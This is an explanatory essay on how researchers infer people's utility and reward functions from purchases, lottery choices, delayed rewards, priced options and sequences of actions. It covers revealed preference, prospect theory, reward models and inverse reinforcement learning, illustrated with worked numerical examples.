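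Indifference probabilities need no common unit either. They are ratios of utility differences, so the 60% and 20% in the library example can be compared directly. An exchange rate, which is how much of one good an agent will give up for a unit of another, is also a ratio within a single utility function. If a person would give up four hospital beds for a park and a machine would give up one, the person's rate is four times the machine's however their utilities are scaled, but we can't tell from this whether the person cares more about parks or less about beds.

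Using the noise in choices as the unit of utility for both the person and the machine equates only how consistently they choose. On this scale, someone who cares intensely but answers carelessly can have the same utility gap between two options as someone who cares mildly but answers very carefully.

We need a common unit to say who gains more, whether one party's gain outweighs the other's loss, or which option has the greatest total utility. To say which party is better off, we also need a common zero. Suppose the town switches its plan from the clinic to the park. The person's utility rises from 0.05 to 1 and the machine's falls from 1 to 0, and no rescaling will change who gains and who loses. But whether the gain is larger than the loss depends on the unit, so anyone who compares them should say which unit they chose and why.

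## Inferring a person's utility function from single choices

The examples so far gave the person's utilities. A researcher has to infer them from choices, and what they can learn depends on the kind of choice. Spending decisions reveal only a ranking. Choices between lotteries also reveal the ratios of utility differences that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem makes meaningful. Choices between priced options reveal exchange rates.

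### Spending a budget

Suppose a shopper buys only bread and cheese. On Monday a loaf costs £1 and a cheese £2, and the shopper buys two loaves and four cheeses. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys four loaves and two cheeses.

| | Cost of Monday's basket (2 loaves, 4 cheeses) | Cost of Tuesday's basket (4 loaves, 2 cheeses) |
|---|---|---|
| At Monday's prices | £10 | £8 |
| At Tuesday's prices | £8 | £10 |

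On Monday the shopper could have had Tuesday's basket and kept £2, so Monday's basket must be the better one. On Tuesday the shopper could have had Monday's basket and kept £2, so Tuesday's must be the better one. No utility function on which more food is always better fits both purchases. (The proviso matters, because a function that gives every basket the same utility fits any purchases at all.)

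The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this test to longer chains of purchases. Let $x^t$ be the basket the shopper buys at prices $p^t$. The purchase reveals $x^t$ to be at least as good as any basket that cost no more at those prices, and strictly better than any basket that cost less. Under GARP, if a chain of purchases reveals $x^1$ to be at least as good as $x^2$, $x^2$ at least as good as $x^3$, and so on down to $x^K$, then no purchase may reveal $x^K$ to be strictly better than $x^1$.

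Anyone who maximises such a utility function obviously satisfies GARP. Sydney Afriat proved the surprising converse in 1967, and Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, explain how it works. If a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, we can find a number $u^t$ and a positive number $\lambda^t$ for each purchase such that

$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t\cdot(x^s - x^t)$$

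for every pair of purchases $s$ and $t$. Here $u^t$ is the utility of the basket and $\lambda^t$ is roughly what an extra pound was worth to the shopper that day. For the shopper above, the inequalities are $u^2 \le u^1 - 2\lambda^1$ and $u^1 \le u^2 - 2\lambda^2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -2(\lambda^1+\lambda^2)$, which is impossible.

Now take a shopper who buys six loaves and two cheeses on Monday, and two loaves and six cheeses on Tuesday. Each basket costs £10 on its own day and £14 on the other, so there is no contradiction. The inequalities hold with both $u$'s equal to 0 and both $\lambda$'s equal to 1, and Afriat's recipe turns these numbers into a utility function for any amounts $b$ of bread and $c$ of cheese:

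$$U(b,c) = \min(b+2c,\; 2b+c) - 10.$$

No basket the shopper could afford on either day scores above 0, and the two purchases score exactly 0. But the inequalities also hold if we set $u^2$ to 1 or to −1, so the shopper could prefer either Tuesday's basket or Monday's. More purchases would narrow the possibilities, but even a long record gives only a ranking.

Few people pass GARP exactly, so researchers usually report how nearly they pass. To calculate Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, they treat a purchased basket as preferred to another only if the other cost less than some fraction $e$ of the money spent. The index is the largest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear. The first shopper's rejected baskets cost £8. At $e = 0.9$ the threshold is £9, so the contradiction remains. At $e = 0.8$ the threshold is £8, so the contradiction disappears and the index is 0.8.

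This shopper's index of 0.8 means only that, under some utility function, every basket the shopper bought was at least as good as any basket costing less than 80% as much. Many papers would say that the shopper wasted 20% of the money. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste makes sense only relative to a goal, and the goal can't be utility, since no utility function fully fits the purchases. The goal can't be getting the same baskets for less either. Our shopper could have saved exactly 20% by buying each basket on the other day, but the same swap saves 35% in one of Echenique's examples where the index is also 0.8.

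The index is also a poor guide to who is more consistent. Echenique imagines Alice and Bob, who each switch between the same two sets of tastes. Alice acts on one set in nine periods out of ten, and Bob alternates. Both score 0.8, because the index depends on the worst contradiction, not on how often contradictions occur.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, computed the index twice for the same 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China, once from 22 decisions about dividing tokens between two risky accounts and once from two years of meat and vegetable purchases. The averages were almost identical (0.941 and 0.946), but the two scores were uncorrelated across customers. Chen and colleagues also shuffled each customer's own spending shares at random among the budgets and checked how often the shuffled choices scored as well as the real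 ones. By this test, 77% of the customers were approximately maximising a utility function in the experiment but only 23% in the supermarket, despite the similar averages. A score of 0.94 therefore means little until we know what random choices would score on the same budgets. The same is true of scores from the budget experiment on a language model in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023).

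### Lotteries

The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that a person finds just as good as the lottery. Researchers can find it with a price list, which is a series of simple choices. In one list from *Context matters* (Zhou and Hey, 2017), every row offers a choice between a 70% chance of £15 (otherwise nothing) and a sure sum, which rises from £1.50 in the first row to £15 in the tenth. Suppose someone turns down £4.50 but takes £6. If we set the utility of nothing to 0 and the utility of £15 to 1, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.7, so this person's utility reaches 0.7 somewhere between £4.50 and £6. Lists with other probabilities give other points on the person's utility curve.

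Researchers usually summarise the whole curve with one number, $r$, the coefficient of relative risk aversion:

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r}.$$

(At $r = 1$, the utility function is logarithmic.) Someone with $r = 0$ cares only about the average payout, and a higher $r$ means more caution. For the person above, a certainty equivalent of £6 would give $r = 0.61$ and one of £4.50 would give $r = 0.70$, so the one list places $r$ between those two values.

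*Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) contains the best-known list. The safe option pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both options and rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. A person with $r = 0$ takes the safe option in the first four rows and then switches to the risky one. A person whose utility is the square root of the money ($r = 0.5$) switches after six rows.

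| Safe choices | Implied $r$ | Small cash prizes | Prizes 20 times larger, hypothetical | Prizes 20 times larger, in cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | below −0.15 | 8% | 15% | 6% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 29% | 13% |
| 5–6 | 0.15 to 0.68 | 49% | 41% | 42% |
| 7–10 | above 0.68 | 17% | 15% | 39% |

If the formula were right, multiplying every prize by 20 would multiply every utility by the same number, so nobody would change their answers. People did choose much as they had for small sums when the larger prizes were hypothetical, but they chose much more cautiously when the prizes were real cash, so a single $r$ does not describe their choices across stakes. This complicates comparisons with a language model, which can be tested only with hypothetical prizes.

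The procedure also affects the estimate. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised a way to ask directly for the certainty equivalent. The participant names a sum, and a computer draws one at random. If the computer's sum is higher, the participant receives it, and otherwise the participant plays the lottery. Naming too high a sum risks getting the lottery when a better sure sum was on offer, and naming too low a sum risks getting a sure sum worse than the lottery, so the participant does best by naming their true certainty equivalent. Zhou and Hey gave 96 people a version of this task, along with price lists, separate pairwise choices, and questions about dividing money between possible outcomes. They fitted four models to the answers. The estimates of risk aversion depended more on the procedure than on the model, which is a strong reason to use the same procedure for a person and a machine.

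### Delayed rewards

To value a delayed reward, the researcher also needs to know how quickly rewards lose value with time. In the matching method, the researcher asks what sum in a year would be exactly as good as £100 today. Suppose the answer is £125. Under exponential discounting, which almost all economists accepted in the early 1980s according to Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, in *Measuring Time Preferences*, each year of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor, here 0.8. Under hyperbolic discounting, a sum $A$ that arrives after $t$ years is worth

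$$V = \frac{A}{1+kt},$$

and the answer of £125 makes $k$ equal to 0.25. One answer can't tell the two models apart, but a question about a longer delay can. To match £100 today, the exponential discounter needs £931 in ten years and the hyperbolic discounter only £350.

The hyperbolic discounter also changes their mind. Offered £100 now or £120 in a year, they take the £100, because the £120 is worth only £96 to them now. If both payments are moved five years further away, the values become £44 and £48, and they prefer to wait for the £120. Five years later, when the £100 is available immediately, they will want to switch back. The exponential discounter chooses the earlier payment both times. Cheung (2024) compares both models with a third, in which people are biased towards the present but otherwise discount exponentially. A researcher who adopts the hyperbolic or present-biased model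 has to specify which moment's utility function counts as the person's.

These calculations assume that £125 is 1.25 times as good as £100. If the person's utility is the square root of the money, the yearly factor is 0.89 instead of 0.8, so the researcher also needs the lottery questions. Cohen and colleagues warn that choices between money now and money later partly reflect things other than time preference. Someone might take the £100 because the rent is due, or because they doubt that the later payment will arrive.

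Researchers can also infer the discount rate from a series of choices instead of asking for a matching sum. *How to measure time preferences* compares the two approaches. Matching fit the hyperbolic formula better, but choices better predicted whether people smoked and paid off their credit cards. I would put more weight on the second result, since a close fit to a formula is of little use if the formula predicts behaviour worse.

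### Willingness to pay

In a discrete-choice experiment, people choose between options that differ in a few attributes, one of which is usually the cost. Suppose a resident chooses repeatedly between library plans that differ in how many days a week the library opens and what it costs the household each year. The researcher assumes that

$$u = d \times \text{days} - c \times \text{cost}$$

and fits the logit version of the random utility model, choosing the $d$ and $c$ that make the observed answers most probable.

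With two questions we can do this by hand. When one plan offers three more days for £40 more, the resident picks it 65% of the time. When it offers only one more day for £40 more, the resident picks it 35% of the time. In the logit model, the utility gap is the logarithm of the odds, which is 0.62 for 65% and −0.62 for 35%. So

$$3d - 40c = 0.62, \qquad d - 40c = -0.62.$$

Subtracting gives $2d = 1.24$, so $d$ is 0.62 and $c$ is 0.031. Dividing $d$ by $c$ gives the resident's willingness to pay, £20 a year for each extra day.

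Dividing one coefficient by the other cancels the effect of noise on their size. A resident with the same tastes who answers more erratically might pick the same plans 58% and 42% of the time. Both coefficients would then be half as large, but their ratio would still be £20. Willingness to pay is therefore one of the better quantities to compare between a person and a machine, provided that money matters to both.

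The estimate is also unreliable when people mostly ignore the cost. If the cost coefficient were a tenth as large, the willingness to pay would be £200 a day, and it would be hard to tell whether the resident values libraries highly or just skipped the line about cost. The formula also assumes that the sixth day is worth as much as the first. A researcher can relax this assumption by adding a term, but this requires asking more questions.

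The reward models used in training chatbots are this same logit on a much larger scale, with a neural network in place of the two coefficients. As Zeng and colleagues set out, the developer looks for the reward function $r$ that maximises the average of

$$\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,\,y_w)-r(x,\,y_l))}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the one that the labeller rejected. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the scores for each prompt have their own arbitrary zero. If an answer about tax scores 3 and a poem scores 1, this is no evidence that labellers value the tax advice more.

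Such a function may not capture what the labellers value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

### The Allais choices

All of these methods assume that the person has a stable utility function to find. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that many people make in a way no expected-utility function allows. In one common version, the choices are:

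- £1 million for certain, or a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing;
- an 11% chance of £1 million, or a 10% chance of £5 million (otherwise nothing in both cases).

People often take the certain £1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of £5 million in the second. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that $u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.89\,u(1)$, which simplifies to $0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5)$. The second implies that $0.11\,u(1) < 0.10\,u(5)$. Both options in the first choice include an 89% chance of £1 million that is missing from both options in the second. This is the only difference between the two choices, and the independence axiom requires people to ignore it.

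Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory handles this by replacing probabilities with decision weights. Suppose someone treats a 10% chance as 0.19, an 11% chance as 0.20 and a 99% chance as 0.91, and values £5 million at 1.2 times as much as £1 million. In the first choice, the risky option is worth $0.19 \times 1.2 + (0.91 - 0.19) = 0.948$, which is less than the certain million's value of 1. In the second, the 10% chance of £5 million is worth $0.19 \times 1.2 = 0.228$, which is more than the 0.20 for an 11% chance of £1 million. The person gives much more weight to the step from 99% to certainty than to the step from 10% to 11%.

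Another reply is that the Allais pattern is partly error, and Chen and colleagues cite several recent studies that explain it this way. For example, suppose a person who maximises expected utility with logit noise chooses between a certain prize and an 80% chance of a larger one. If the certain prize has the higher expected utility by 2 units, they pick it 88% of the time. Dividing all the chances by four gives a choice between a 25% chance of the smaller prize and a 20% chance of the larger one. The utility gap shrinks to 0.5, and the person picks the smaller prize only 62% of the time. They will show the Allais-like pattern (the certain prize first, the larger prize second) in 33% of attempts and the reverse pattern in only 7%, even though their preferences satisfy independence. To rule this out, a researcher has to ask the same person many times, because this kind of noise can't make someone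 usually pick the certain prize in the first choice and usually pick the larger prize in the second.

Both replies leave most of the axioms in place, and those may be the bigger problem. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) had people spend 50 budgets on securities that each paid out in one of three equally likely states. They computed the efficiency index for three increasingly strict models: any utility function on which more is better, one that also never favours a dominated option, and expected utility. An option is dominated if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every payout level and a better chance of reaching some. For example, buying one token that pays out on heads is dominated if the same money would buy two that pay out on tails.

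With a pass mark of 0.95, 63% of people passed the first test, 28% the second and 16% the third. So 72% had failed before the third test added independence, and only 12% failed because of independence alone. The modern version of prospect theory also rules out dominated choices, so among the people who failed, it can account for only that 12%. The pass mark is arbitrary, and Echenique's doubts about the index apply here too. But at the other pass marks Dembo and colleagues show, three to six times as many people failed before independence was added as failed because of it alone. This suggests that most failures have causes other than the independence axiom, which economists have spent decades trying to fix.

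### Losses and framing

Prospect theory also treats outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now. It includes loss aversion, which means that losses weigh more than equal gains. If losses count double, a coin toss that wins £110 or loses £100 is worth $0.5 \times 110 - 0.5 \times 200 = -45$, so the person turns it down. A utility function over total wealth can also explain the refusal, but Holt and Laury mention a widespread belief that the risk aversion needed to explain caution about small sums would imply absurd caution about large ones.

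Some of the evidence on losses depends on whether the money is real. Laury and Holt found that more than half of the people who were cautious about hypothetical gains took risks to avoid hypothetical losses. When the gains and losses were in real cash, the most common pattern was caution about both.

If reference points matter, a list of outcomes is not enough to define a person's utilities. A library that opens three days a week is a gain to a town that had none and a loss to a town whose library opened every day. The researcher has to tell the person which town they live in and tell the machine the same thing.

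A change in framing can reverse a person's apparent attitude to risk. Holt and Laury describe an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in which people asked high prices for lotteries they owned and offered low prices for lotteries they did not. Someone who won't sell a 50% chance of £20 for less than £12, but won't pay more than £8 for it, seems to like risk as a seller and dislike it as a buyer. An average of the two might not describe any choice the person would make.

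Consistent answers don't rule out such effects. Chen and colleagues cite work by Ariely and others on "coherent arbitrariness", in which an arbitrary number people have just seen affects how much they will pay, but they then respond sensibly to changes in price and quality. Such a person could get a perfect GARP score and still have given quite different answers after seeing a different number.

### Neither better, worse nor equal

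The philosopher Ruth Chang raises a more basic objection, which *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) applies to machine learning. Someone tastes an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream would make the pie tastier. If the pie and the sorbet were equally tasty, the pie with cream would have to be tastier than the sorbet, but the person may still find neither tastier. In that case, the pie and the sorbet were not equally tasty, and Chang calls them "on a par".

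Numbers can't represent two options when neither is better and they aren't equally good, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Goodman concludes that we can infer less from a choice than economists assume. If Alice picks pie over sorbet, we can't infer that she thinks the pie is at least as good. A system that learns her objective from her choices would treat her pick as a preference, even though she settled it by an act of will.

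One could reply that Alice isn't sure which dessert she likes better. Chang answers that Alice has tasted both and is the authority on how they taste to her. I am not convinced that people have this much authority over their own preferences, given the men who explained why they preferred a photograph they had not chosen.

Choices provide a partial test. Suppose Alice picks pie over sorbet half the time, and pie with cream over plain pie 95% of the time. A logit utility function then predicts that she will also pick pie with cream over sorbet 95% of the time. If she does so only 55% of the time, the simple logit is wrong. That result would fit parity, but it would also fit a model in which Alice's taste for pie varies from day to day. Such variation affects her choice between pie and sorbet but cancels out when she chooses between two pies. I doubt that choices alone can distinguish the two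 explanations.

If parity is real, one option is to represent Alice's preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one. One function might rate the sorbet at 2, the pie at 1 and the pie with cream at 1.1, and another might rate them at 1, 2 and 2.1. Alice prefers one dessert to another only if every function in the set rates it higher. She then prefers pie with cream to plain pie, but has no preference between either pie and the sorbet. A machine that picked the sorbet for her would not contradict her preferences, whereas a comparison based on one fitted function might count that choice as an error.

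### Showing or telling

Choices can mislead in many ways, so one alternative is to ask people to describe what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* tests this with 267 American adults. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and then chose from 13 new pairs. The experimenters gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the person's first 13 choices and another copy the written instructions, then counted how often each copy predicted the new choices.

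| What the prediction used | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |
| A utility function fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Choices did better than instructions, but only by three percentage points, and two well-chosen pairs were enough to match the instructions. The instructions seem to have done worse because of how people wrote them. When Claude wrote instructions based on a person's 13 choices, the agent that followed them did about as well as the one that saw the choices. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as the average person's and far more likely to mention expected value. The main results held when the experimenters replaced Claude with GPT-5.4, although the instructions GPT wrote did no better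 than people's.

The fitted function in the last row of the table was the standard formula for risk aversion with logit noise, and it predicted as well as a frontier language model. Replacing it with prospect theory gave similar results, even though three-quarters of the participants had shown at least one Allais-type pattern or its reverse. Thirteen choices per person are probably too few for a richer model to predict better. We also don't know how close 75% is to the highest achievable accuracy, because people would not always give the same answers if they faced the same 13 pairs twice.

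Choices predicted better than instructions for 46% of people, instructions predicted better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Each additional Allais-type pattern a person showed lowered the accuracy of predictions from instructions by 4.1 points and from choices by 2.6, so the people who fit the standard theory worst had the most to gain from giving choices instead of instructions.

Participants were not good at judging which of the two agents was more accurate. When the agents differed in accuracy, 56% of participants chose the more accurate one to act for them, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

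## Inferring a person's utility function from sequences of actions

Most of what people do, unlike a choice between two lotteries, is part of a longer sequence of actions. Someone who turns left outside their front door does so because of where the turn leads, and has to make more choices on the way. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such sequences to infer what a person wants, in the form of a reward function. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting with a reward function and searching for behaviour that scores well.

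### From rewards to behaviour

The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has these parts:

- A state $s$ is the situation the person is in, such as being at home or in the park.
- An action $a$ is something the person can do there.
- The transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the action leads to state $s'$.
- The reward $R(s,a)$ is the utility of that one step.
- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay, as in exponential discounting.
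- A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

The person tries to maximise the discounted sum of rewards, so the value of an action includes everything that follows from it:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Suppose a commuter can walk to work through a park or along the high street. Each route has two stretches. The first has a reward of 0 on both routes, and the second has a reward of 5 in the park and 2.5 on the high street. With a discount factor of 0.8, which is unrealistically low but keeps the arithmetic short, turning towards the park is worth $0.8 \times 5 = 4$ and turning towards the high street is worth $0.8 \times 2.5 = 2$. A researcher sees only which way the commuter turns and wants to infer the rewards of 5 and 2.5.

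### Ng and Russell's version

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000, assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal. In the simplest case the reward depends only on the state, so it is the same whichever action the person takes there. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the reward then drops out of the comparison between actions, which leaves the condition

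$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

for every state $s$ and every alternative action $a$. Here $V(s')$ is the discounted reward that the person can expect from $s'$ onwards.

A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it always fits the observed behaviour. Ng and Russell therefore chose, from the many reward functions that fit, the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relay the main criticism of this rule, that it assumes the person's behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives. People sometimes choose the worse option, and researchers never list everything a person cares about.

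For some purposes the ambiguity does no harm. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes an algorithm that learns to perform a task about as well as an expert. It scores behaviour on a list of features (for a commuter, perhaps minutes, hills and shade) and looks for a policy with the same discounted totals as the expert's. If the reward is a weighted sum of those features, equal totals mean equal reward, whatever the weights are. The algorithm therefore gets close to the expert's performance even though it may never recover the expert's reward function. A researcher who wants to compare the commuter's utilities with a machine's does need to know the weights.

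### Two versions that allow for noise

The Bayesian version, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, assumes that the person takes better actions more often:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

This is the logit formula again, with the long-run value $Q$ in place of the utility of a single outcome. The rationality parameter $\beta$ is the inverse of the noise scale, so a higher $\beta$ means more consistent choices. The researcher starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and updates it after every action. Suppose the commuter either values route A by 2 more than route B or values them equally, and the researcher starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 50%. With $\beta = 1$, the commuter has an 88% chance of choosing A on any day under the first hypothesis and a 50% chance under the second. Seeing the commuter take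 route A once raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 64%, and seeing it five times in a row raises it to 94%.

The maximum-entropy version, due to Brian Ziebart and colleagues, starts from Abbeel and Ng's matching of totals. Many policies have the same feature totals as the person's behaviour, and Ziebart and colleagues choose the most random of them, on the grounds that anything less random would build in structure that the data don't support. The solution turns out to be an exponential formula too. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a whole path $\tau$ is

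$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

leaving out the discount factor, so a path whose total reward is 1 higher is 2.7 times as likely.

The two formulas look alike but can give different answers. Suppose the high street splits into two side streets, and all three routes to work are equally good. In the Bayesian version, the commuter chooses between the park and the high street with equal probability, then picks a side street if needed, so he takes the park on half of days. In the maximum-entropy version, he takes each route on a third of days. If he actually takes the park on a third of days, a researcher using the Bayesian version concludes that the park is worse by 0.69, while one using the maximum-entropy version concludes that the routes are equally good.

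Economists had already arrived at nearly the same mathematics. Rawat and Rust show that the maximum-entropy version gives the same choice probabilities as dynamic discrete choice, a method that Rust applied to economic decisions in the 1980s. But in the economists' model, the commuter who takes the high street on 12% of days does so for reasons that the researcher can't see, such as a letter to post, whereas the Bayesian version treats those trips as mistakes. A machine designed to help the commuter would steer them into the park every day under the Bayesian interpretation, but leave them alone under the economists' interpretation.

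These methods predict well. Ziebart and colleagues correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths of Pittsburgh taxi drivers on trips they had not used for fitting. The largest published application, according to Rawat and Rust, fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

### When the person knows the machine is learning

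The methods described so far assume that the person acts as if nobody were watching. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which models the interaction between a person and a machine as a game. Both players receive the same payoff, the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The machine does best by working out what the person wants and acting on it, so the person benefits from making their preferences easy to infer.

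A person in this game may therefore act differently from someone who is only doing the task. Suppose the commuter prefers the park by only 0.5. On ordinary days, with $\beta = 1$, they take it 62% of the time. If they know that a machine will plan their walks for the next year from these ten days, they have good reason to take the park on all ten. A machine that assumes the commuter is teaching it will correctly conclude that they prefer the park. A researcher who assumes the walks are ordinary and fits a logit to them will get an infinite maximum-likelihood estimate of the utility gap. A machine that assumes it is being taught may make the opposite mistake and infer a preference from an accidental detour.

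### The size of the gap

Suppose instead that the researcher has watched the commuter for a long time and knows that they take route A on 88% of days. The log-odds are $\log(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$, so

$$\beta\,(Q_A - Q_B) = 2.$$

For the moment we can treat each route as a single action, so that the difference in value is a difference in reward. That difference is 2 if the researcher assumes that $\beta$ is 1, and 0.5 if they assume that it is 4. Watching for another year would make the 88% more precise but wouldn't help the researcher choose between these values of $\beta$. The unit of every logit utility is arbitrary in this way, which is fairly harmless because the commuter prefers the park either way.

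The same data also fit $\beta = -1$ and a gap of −2. This commuter wants to walk along the high street but plans perversely, taking an option less often the better it is, so they also end up in the park on 88% of days. The data therefore don't settle even which route the commuter wants, and a machine that guessed wrong would choose the route they like less.

### Potential shaping

Even a researcher who knows exactly how the commuter plans can't recover the rewards of the individual stretches. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and replace the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

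$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This change is called potential shaping. It adds a bonus to the person's reward when they enter a state and subtracts it when they leave. The bonus comes one step before the subtraction, and the factor $\gamma$ exactly offsets this delay, so all routes from a given starting point keep their relative values.

If the high street has a potential of 10 and every other state has 0, the first stretch of route B gains $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ and the second loses 10.

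| Route and reward function | First stretch | Second stretch | Value at $\gamma = 0.8$ | Value at $\gamma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, either reward | 0 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| B, original reward | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| B, shaped reward | 8 | −7.5 | 2 | 4.25 |

Suppose one commuter quite likes the high street, while another is delighted to reach it but hates walking along it. With a discount factor of 0.8, both walk through the park equally often, so no record of their walks will distinguish them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states more generally that in a given environment, with a known discount factor and the maximum-entropy model, behaviour determines the reward function only up to a potential.

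Ten crossroads with two turnings each have 20 unknown rewards, but the behaviour supplies only ten log-odds, so different rewards can fit the same behaviour. In an extreme example from Rawat and Rust, the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, here −0.13 for turning towards the park and −2.12 for turning towards the high street. In the maximum-entropy model, this reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly, whatever the behaviour is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal for some reward in this model, and that reward need not be the person's own. A perfect fit is therefore not evidence that the model is right.

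The shaped reward can lead to wrong predictions when the environment changes. Suppose roadworks divert the turning for the high street into the park, so that both turnings lead to the same place. The original commuter no longer cares which one they take. But if the researcher has attached the shaped reward of 8 to the turning itself, that turning is worth $8 + 0.8 \times 5 = 12$, against 4 for the other. The researcher would then predict that the commuter takes the diverted turning more than 99.9% of the time.

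Economists usually deal with this ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read fiction in instalments, which assumes that giving up on a story has a reward of zero. This makes it possible to infer unique values for the other rewards, but if the assumption is wrong, the model can fit the readers' behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what they would do under a different pricing scheme.

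A person's actions also depend on their beliefs. The commuter may avoid the high street only because they think it is flooded. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis from rewards to the agent's whole model of the world, and examines which actions remain possible in a new situation given what we can't know about that model. Sometimes a researcher can instead assume what a person wants and infer what they believe. In professional tennis it is reasonable to assume that the server wants to win the game, and Rawat and Rust cite a study that uses this assumption to infer what servers believe about where to aim.

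### Bad planning or different wants

The perverse commuter is a special case of a general result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. The researcher observes only the behaviour, $p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function.

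Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function, and show that this preference doesn't help. Take the shortest program for any pair that fits the behaviour. A short extra instruction applies the planner to the reward, which yields the behaviour itself. A few more instructions turn the behaviour into any of these explanations:

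- The person wants nothing, and acts out of fixed habit.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and never looks further ahead.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always picks the worst option.

All three are therefore at most a few instructions longer than the simplest possible explanation. The reversed commuter adds even less length. If $(p, R)$ fits, so does the pair with reward function $-R$ and a planner that first flips the sign of its reward, and two minus signs hardly lengthen a program.

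The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since the correct answer could be a single symbol in a contrived one. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation most of us would accept is much longer than the silly ones. It would have to account for details such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway people more when they price chocolate than when they price wine. The result about reversed preferences doesn't depend on this argument.

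Such an ambiguity wouldn't matter in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if a rival to general relativity made exactly the same predictions, we could use either theory. But a machine that acts on a person's behalf needs to know more than what the person will do next. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that if any reward function is possible, then whatever the machine does, there is one under which its regret is at least half of the largest possible regret.

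Ordinary cases are harder to dismiss than the perverse commuter. Someone who smokes every day and announces each January that they will stop may want to smoke and be good at getting what they want, or may want to stop and be bad at it. Both sorts of people exist and both explanations fit the smoking, but a helpful machine would buy cigarettes for the first and hide them from the second. We make such judgements about each other all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable planning, which we cannot have learned from behaviour alone.

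### Which wrong assumptions do harm

Every method has to assume some planner, and the assumption will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when this matters. They suppose that a researcher with unlimited data fits a reward function using one model of behaviour, while the person being observed follows another. The fitted reward passes their strict test if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, and a weaker test if the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

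A wrong value of $\beta$ still passes the strict test, as long as it is positive. Assuming $\beta = 4$ when the true value is 1 shrinks every inferred reward to a quarter of its correct size but doesn't change any ranking. A wrong value for the corresponding noise parameter in the maximum-entropy version is equally harmless.

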